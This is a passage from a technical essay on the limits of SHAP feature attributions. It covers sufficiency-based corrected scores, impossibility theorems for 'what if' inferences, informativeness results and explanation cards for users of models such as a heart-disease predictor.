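The continuous example is less damaging than the tree example, because $x_2$ is irrelevant only when $x_1$ is exactly 1. At $x_1=0.9$, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, so an analyst interested in similar inputs has good reason to care about $x_2$.

### A value function based on sufficiency

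Létoffé and colleagues don't blame the Shapley value for these results. They blame the value function and propose another:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the tree, the empty coalition and $\{x_2\}$ are worth 0, while $\{x_1\}$ and the full coalition are worth 1. The Shapley values are therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

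This way of scoring features comes from measures of voting power, where a coalition of voters either wins or loses. A feature's score is the proportion of orders in which adding it makes the coalition sufficient. For example, take a model that returns 1 if $x_1=1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1, and suppose all three are 1. A coalition is sufficient if it contains $x_1$ and at least one of the others. This is the same game as Shapley's glove market, with $x_1$ as the left glove, so $x_1$ scores 2/3 and $x_2$ and $x_3$ score 1/6 each.

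Adding a feature can never make a sufficient coalition insufficient, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1 and none can cancel another. A feature therefore scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, which is what many users already assume a zero means. If a feature's corrected score is zero, changing that feature alone can't change the prediction by more than the tolerance.

A milder correction leaves the SHAP software unchanged but replaces the model's output with 1 when the prediction matches the one for the original input and 0 when it differs. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on 112 inputs across six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger magnitude than a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the corrected version did so for none. The trees came from the group's earlier work on misleading scores, so 43 in 112 is not evidence of how often this happens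 in practice.

### What the correction costs

Checking that a coalition is sufficient means proving that no combination of values for the other features changes the prediction. For a neural network, this is the kind of verification problem that made Verified SHAP slow. The corrected scores are NP-hard to compute even for a family of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time.

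The group's software, nuSHAP, therefore samples orders of the features and checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A coalition counts as sufficient if no sampled input has the same values as the explained input on those features but a different prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not fully reflect the model. If the sample is a dataset of precise measurements, few rows will match the explained input on even one feature, so a single feature could look sufficient merely because data are scarce. The group suggests treating close values as equal, which requires choosing another tolerance.

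One study compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 MNIST digits. It measured the overlap between top-five lists on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris data, 0.37 on census data and 0.00 on MNIST. The study concludes that the scores have essentially no correlation and that SHAP is therefore flawed in practice. But iris has only four features and MNIST has 784 pixels, so random lists would overlap far more on iris. And since the two tools compute Shapley values for different games, the disagreement doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

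Corrected scores also lose information about the size of a feature's effect. Suppose a model returns $1000x_1+x_2$ and the tolerance is zero. Changing either feature changes the output, so only the full coalition is sufficient and each feature scores 1/2. In a linear model with $n$ features and no zero coefficients, each feature would score $1/n$ whatever its coefficient. Létoffé and colleagues chose this deliberately, since they require the scores to depend only on whether other outputs differ from the prediction, not on how much they differ.

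With a larger tolerance, the scores partly reflect the size of changes in the output, but they jump as the tolerance varies. In the tree, they are (1, 0) for a tolerance below 1/2, (1/2, 1/2) from 1/2 up to 3/2, and (0, 0) from 3/2 on, where every output counts as the same. Corrected scores are also never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

Database researchers have encountered similar problems with Shapley values, which they use to measure how much each fact in a database is responsible for a query's answer. They usually give a set of facts the value 1 if it yields the answer and 0 otherwise. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) object in *Shapley Revisited* that the resulting scores are #P-hard to compute even for some simple queries and have no natural unit, such as dollars or rows. Seemingly unrelated facts can also change the relative scores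 of two facts.

They argue that the axioms don't settle the matter, because their meaning depends on how one turns a query into a game. They find only two of the four axioms clearly desirable for this purpose and consider one meaningless. Additivity is the obvious difficulty, because adding two games that only take the values 0 and 1 can give a value of 2, which no yes-or-no query can return.

Bienvenu and colleagues instead score a fact by adding up the weights of the minimal sufficient sets that contain it, where a set's weight depends on its size. In the glove game, the minimal sets are $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_1,x_3\}$. If each set has a weight of 1/2, $x_1$ scores 1, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ each score 1/2. They prove that such scores are also Shapley values, but of a different game. They suggest adapting the idea to SHAP, which would take more computation.

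We could also reward certainty without discarding size by defining a coalition's value as the reduction in the expected squared distance between the model's output and the prediction. In the tree, that distance is 5/8 with no features known, 1/8 with only $x_2$ known, and 0 once $x_1$ is known. The Shapley values are 3/8 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$, so the decisive feature ranks first. But the irrelevant feature still gets credit, because knowing $x_2$ usually helps someone who doesn't know $x_1$.

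### The case for the original scores

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and it isn't defined to rank them by sufficiency. In the tree, it divides this difference sensibly. The output is 1/4 above average. Learning that $x_2=1$ raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. Learning that $x_1=1$ fixes the output at 1, which is above the 3/4 expected when neither feature is known but below the 5/4 expected when $x_2$ is known. Setting $x_1$ to 0 would raise the output to 3/2. It is therefore reasonable to say that $x_2$ pushed the output up and that $x_1$, on balance, did not. Learning $x_1$ removes uncertainty about the output, which an expected value doesn't measure.

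Scores based on relevance can also omit information a user would want. Suppose a model returns 1 if $x_1=1$ or $x_2=0$, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), $x_1$ is sufficient and $x_2$ is irrelevant, so the corrected scores are 1 and 0. But when $x_1$ is unknown, $x_2=1$ lowers the chance of a 1 from 3/4 to 1/2. The SHAP values are 3/8 for $x_1$ and −1/8 for $x_2$, and the negative value reflects this effect.

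Sufficiency is also a strict standard: a feature that makes a prediction 99.99% certain is not sufficient if one rare combination of the other features could change the prediction. In a large neural network, some strange input can probably change almost any prediction unless nearly every feature is fixed. Most features would then count as relevant, and the corrected scores would do little to distinguish the ones that mattered.

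Part of the disagreement is about the word "misleading", which Létoffé and colleagues define as a mismatch with relevance. SHAP is defined to measure something else, so it is bound to be misleading in their sense. They also quote a defence of SHAP that cites its effectiveness in practice and its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and reply that popularity can't establish rigour. They are right that this defence doesn't address the counterexample, but the argument that SHAP measures something other than relevance does.

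Many users read SHAP scores to find which features they could change without affecting the prediction, and the counterexample still shows that this is unsound. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. In the tree, the same reasoning would wrongly imply that $x_1$ could be changed without affecting the prediction.

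### Why an attribution can't settle a "what if" question

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of inference fails far more generally. They consider someone who uses a feature's attribution to infer how the output would change if that feature moved slightly while the others stayed fixed. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

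Two invented loan models that use only income show the difficulty. Each model's explanation compares an applicant who earns $50,000 with a baseline income of $20,000.

| Income | $20,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Model B's score | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Income has an attribution of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both models, but earning more would help the applicant under Model A and hurt them under Model B. The attribution depends on the scores at $50,000 and $20,000, while the effect of earning more depends on the scores just above $50,000.

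The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. *Completeness* is efficiency, meaning here that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline data. *Linearity* means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Interventional and single-baseline SHAP values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients. Conditional SHAP values can lack this form of linearity when features are correlated, because they can assign credit to a feature that the model ignores.

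There are also two assumptions about the setting:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline data lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this when the behaviour within the range is itself piecewise linear.

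The proof uses models that depend on one feature. For such a model, completeness and linearity force the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. We can choose any behaviour for the model within a range around the input, then raise or lower its output outside that range until the average gives any attribution we want. Any attribution is therefore compatible with any local behaviour, so the same score can come from a model whose output rises with the feature near the input or from one whose output falls.

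Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attributions to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Its *specificity* is its lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models with the first behaviour, and its *sensitivity* is the same for the second. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and no test based on the attributions can guarantee a higher sum, however small the range is.

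This is a worst-case guarantee, and training might rarely produce the models for which a test fails. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also averaged over families of simple models. One family consists of the functions $ax^2-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They asked how often the attribution and the slope at $x=1$ have different signs. If the baseline has mean zero (a condition the printed statement omits) and a mean square between 1/2 and 1, the signs differ for 29% to 31% of the models. With higher powers of $x$, the figure can approach 50%.

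### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 inputs per network. The two tasks were to decide whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output.

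SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Methods that examine the model only near the input (gradients, smoothed gradients, and LIME) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The results for the first task are weaker evidence than they look, because the test treated a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would increase the output. That inference is wrong even for a linear model. If the output falls by 2 for every unit of a feature whose average is 5, then a value of 4 has an attribution of +2, yet raising it would lower the output. For features that are above average about half the time, the sign of the attribution would be uninformative about the direction of the effect. In a linear model, dividing the attribution by the feature's deviation from its average would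 give the correct slope, but the test didn't do this. Some researchers do use attributions the way the test did, so the results are good evidence against that practice.

The image results are even weaker evidence about SHAP in particular, because the test concerned single pixels, whereas the SHAP software hid whole blocks of pixels to save time.

### Questions that escape the theorem

Some "what if" questions have reliable answers. For a linear model, SHAP values and the baseline averages determine every slope, except for features that equal their average. For a small enough change to the input of a differentiable model, the gradient perfectly distinguishes sensitive features from insensitive ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can't guarantee this.

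The most general solution is to change the feature, run the model again and compare the outputs. If the output can't change too abruptly, a fixed number of runs is enough to detect an effect with high probability. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this works best for questions about one or a few features. Limiting abrupt changes doesn't fix SHAP, because the theorem still holds for models that satisfy the limit.

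The theorem doesn't cover corrected SHAP scores either, because they don't sum to the difference from the average. If a feature's exact corrected score is zero, changing that feature alone won't change the model's output. But a positive score doesn't guarantee that such a change will have an effect. For example, if a model returns 1 when at least one of two features is 1, and both are 1, each feature scores 1/2, but changing only one has no effect. The scores also have no sign, so an applicant can't tell from them whether to raise or lower a feature.

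### When SHAP values narrow down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether users learn anything substantial about a model from an explanation. Suppose the user knows that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees, and knows its prediction for one input. Many trees are compatible with that prediction. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative* if it narrows these trees to a less complex set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels (Rademacher complexity).

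Under this definition, SHAP values are uninformative for the class of all decision trees and informative for sufficiently shallow ones. A deep tree can produce the required SHAP values at one input and still behave in almost any way elsewhere. A list of SHAP values excludes nearly every tree, but that doesn't make it informative, because the trees that remain can be just as complex as before.

This standard is strict because it assumes the user knows nothing about the model beyond its class. Günther and colleagues point out that a developer can meet it by disclosing that the model is simple or stable, or by providing explanations that hold for a whole region around the input.

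### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, by some of the same researchers, turns this advice into a document for users. An explanation card presents an explanation together with the conclusions it supports for the particular model and input. The system's provider has to work out these conclusions, so the user doesn't need to know the theory.

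In the paper's example, a doctor uses a model that predicts chronic heart disease. The patient is 43, and age has a SHAP value of −0.22. The doctor might draw three conclusions:

- Similar patients have similar SHAP values for age.
- Patients aged 53 have SHAP values near zero, so this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.
- SHAP values rise with age across patients, so the predicted risk rises with age.

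The first conclusion requires SHAP values to be stable around the patient. If, within a region, the SHAP value of each feature $j$ changes by at most $\epsilon_j$, then the model's output changes by at most the sum of the $\epsilon_j$. SHAP values with such a stability guarantee are provably informative in Günther's sense if the region has positive probability and the $\epsilon_j$ are small enough.

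The other two conclusions require the model to be at least approximately additive for inputs close to the patient's. Otherwise, changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features. If ten more years raised the SHAP value of age by 0.1 but lowered that of chest pain during exercise by 0.3, the predicted risk would fall by 0.2. The paper shows a real case in which, as age increases, the SHAP value of age rises across similar patients but the prediction for the patient falls.

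A provider can check for this by measuring how much each feature's SHAP value varies among patients with the same value of that feature. If the average variance is at most $\epsilon$ for each of $d$ features, some additive model approximates the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\epsilon$. This bound is as loose as the similar one for dropping features, but the provider can measure the actual error by fitting an additive model to the SHAP values.

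The card covers the 50 most similar patients. For each feature, it plots their SHAP values and a curve fitted to them. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the provider varies the feature for each of these patients and reruns the model. The doctor can use the plot to estimate the prediction at another age if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

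The dotted lines come from running the model on changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, not from the SHAP values. For a doctor who only wants to know how the prediction depends on age, these lines are the more useful part of the card. The SHAP values explain why this patient's prediction differs from the average.

The researchers suggest that cards could help providers comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires the instructions for high-risk systems to include the information needed to interpret their output. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

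A card for the regression tree, with a region that included all four inputs, would show the problem with its SHAP values. Changing $x_2$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 2 when $x_1=0$ and leaves it unchanged when $x_1=1$, so the dotted lines would be far apart. The user could then see that the SHAP value of 1/4 should not be treated as the effect of changing $x_2$.
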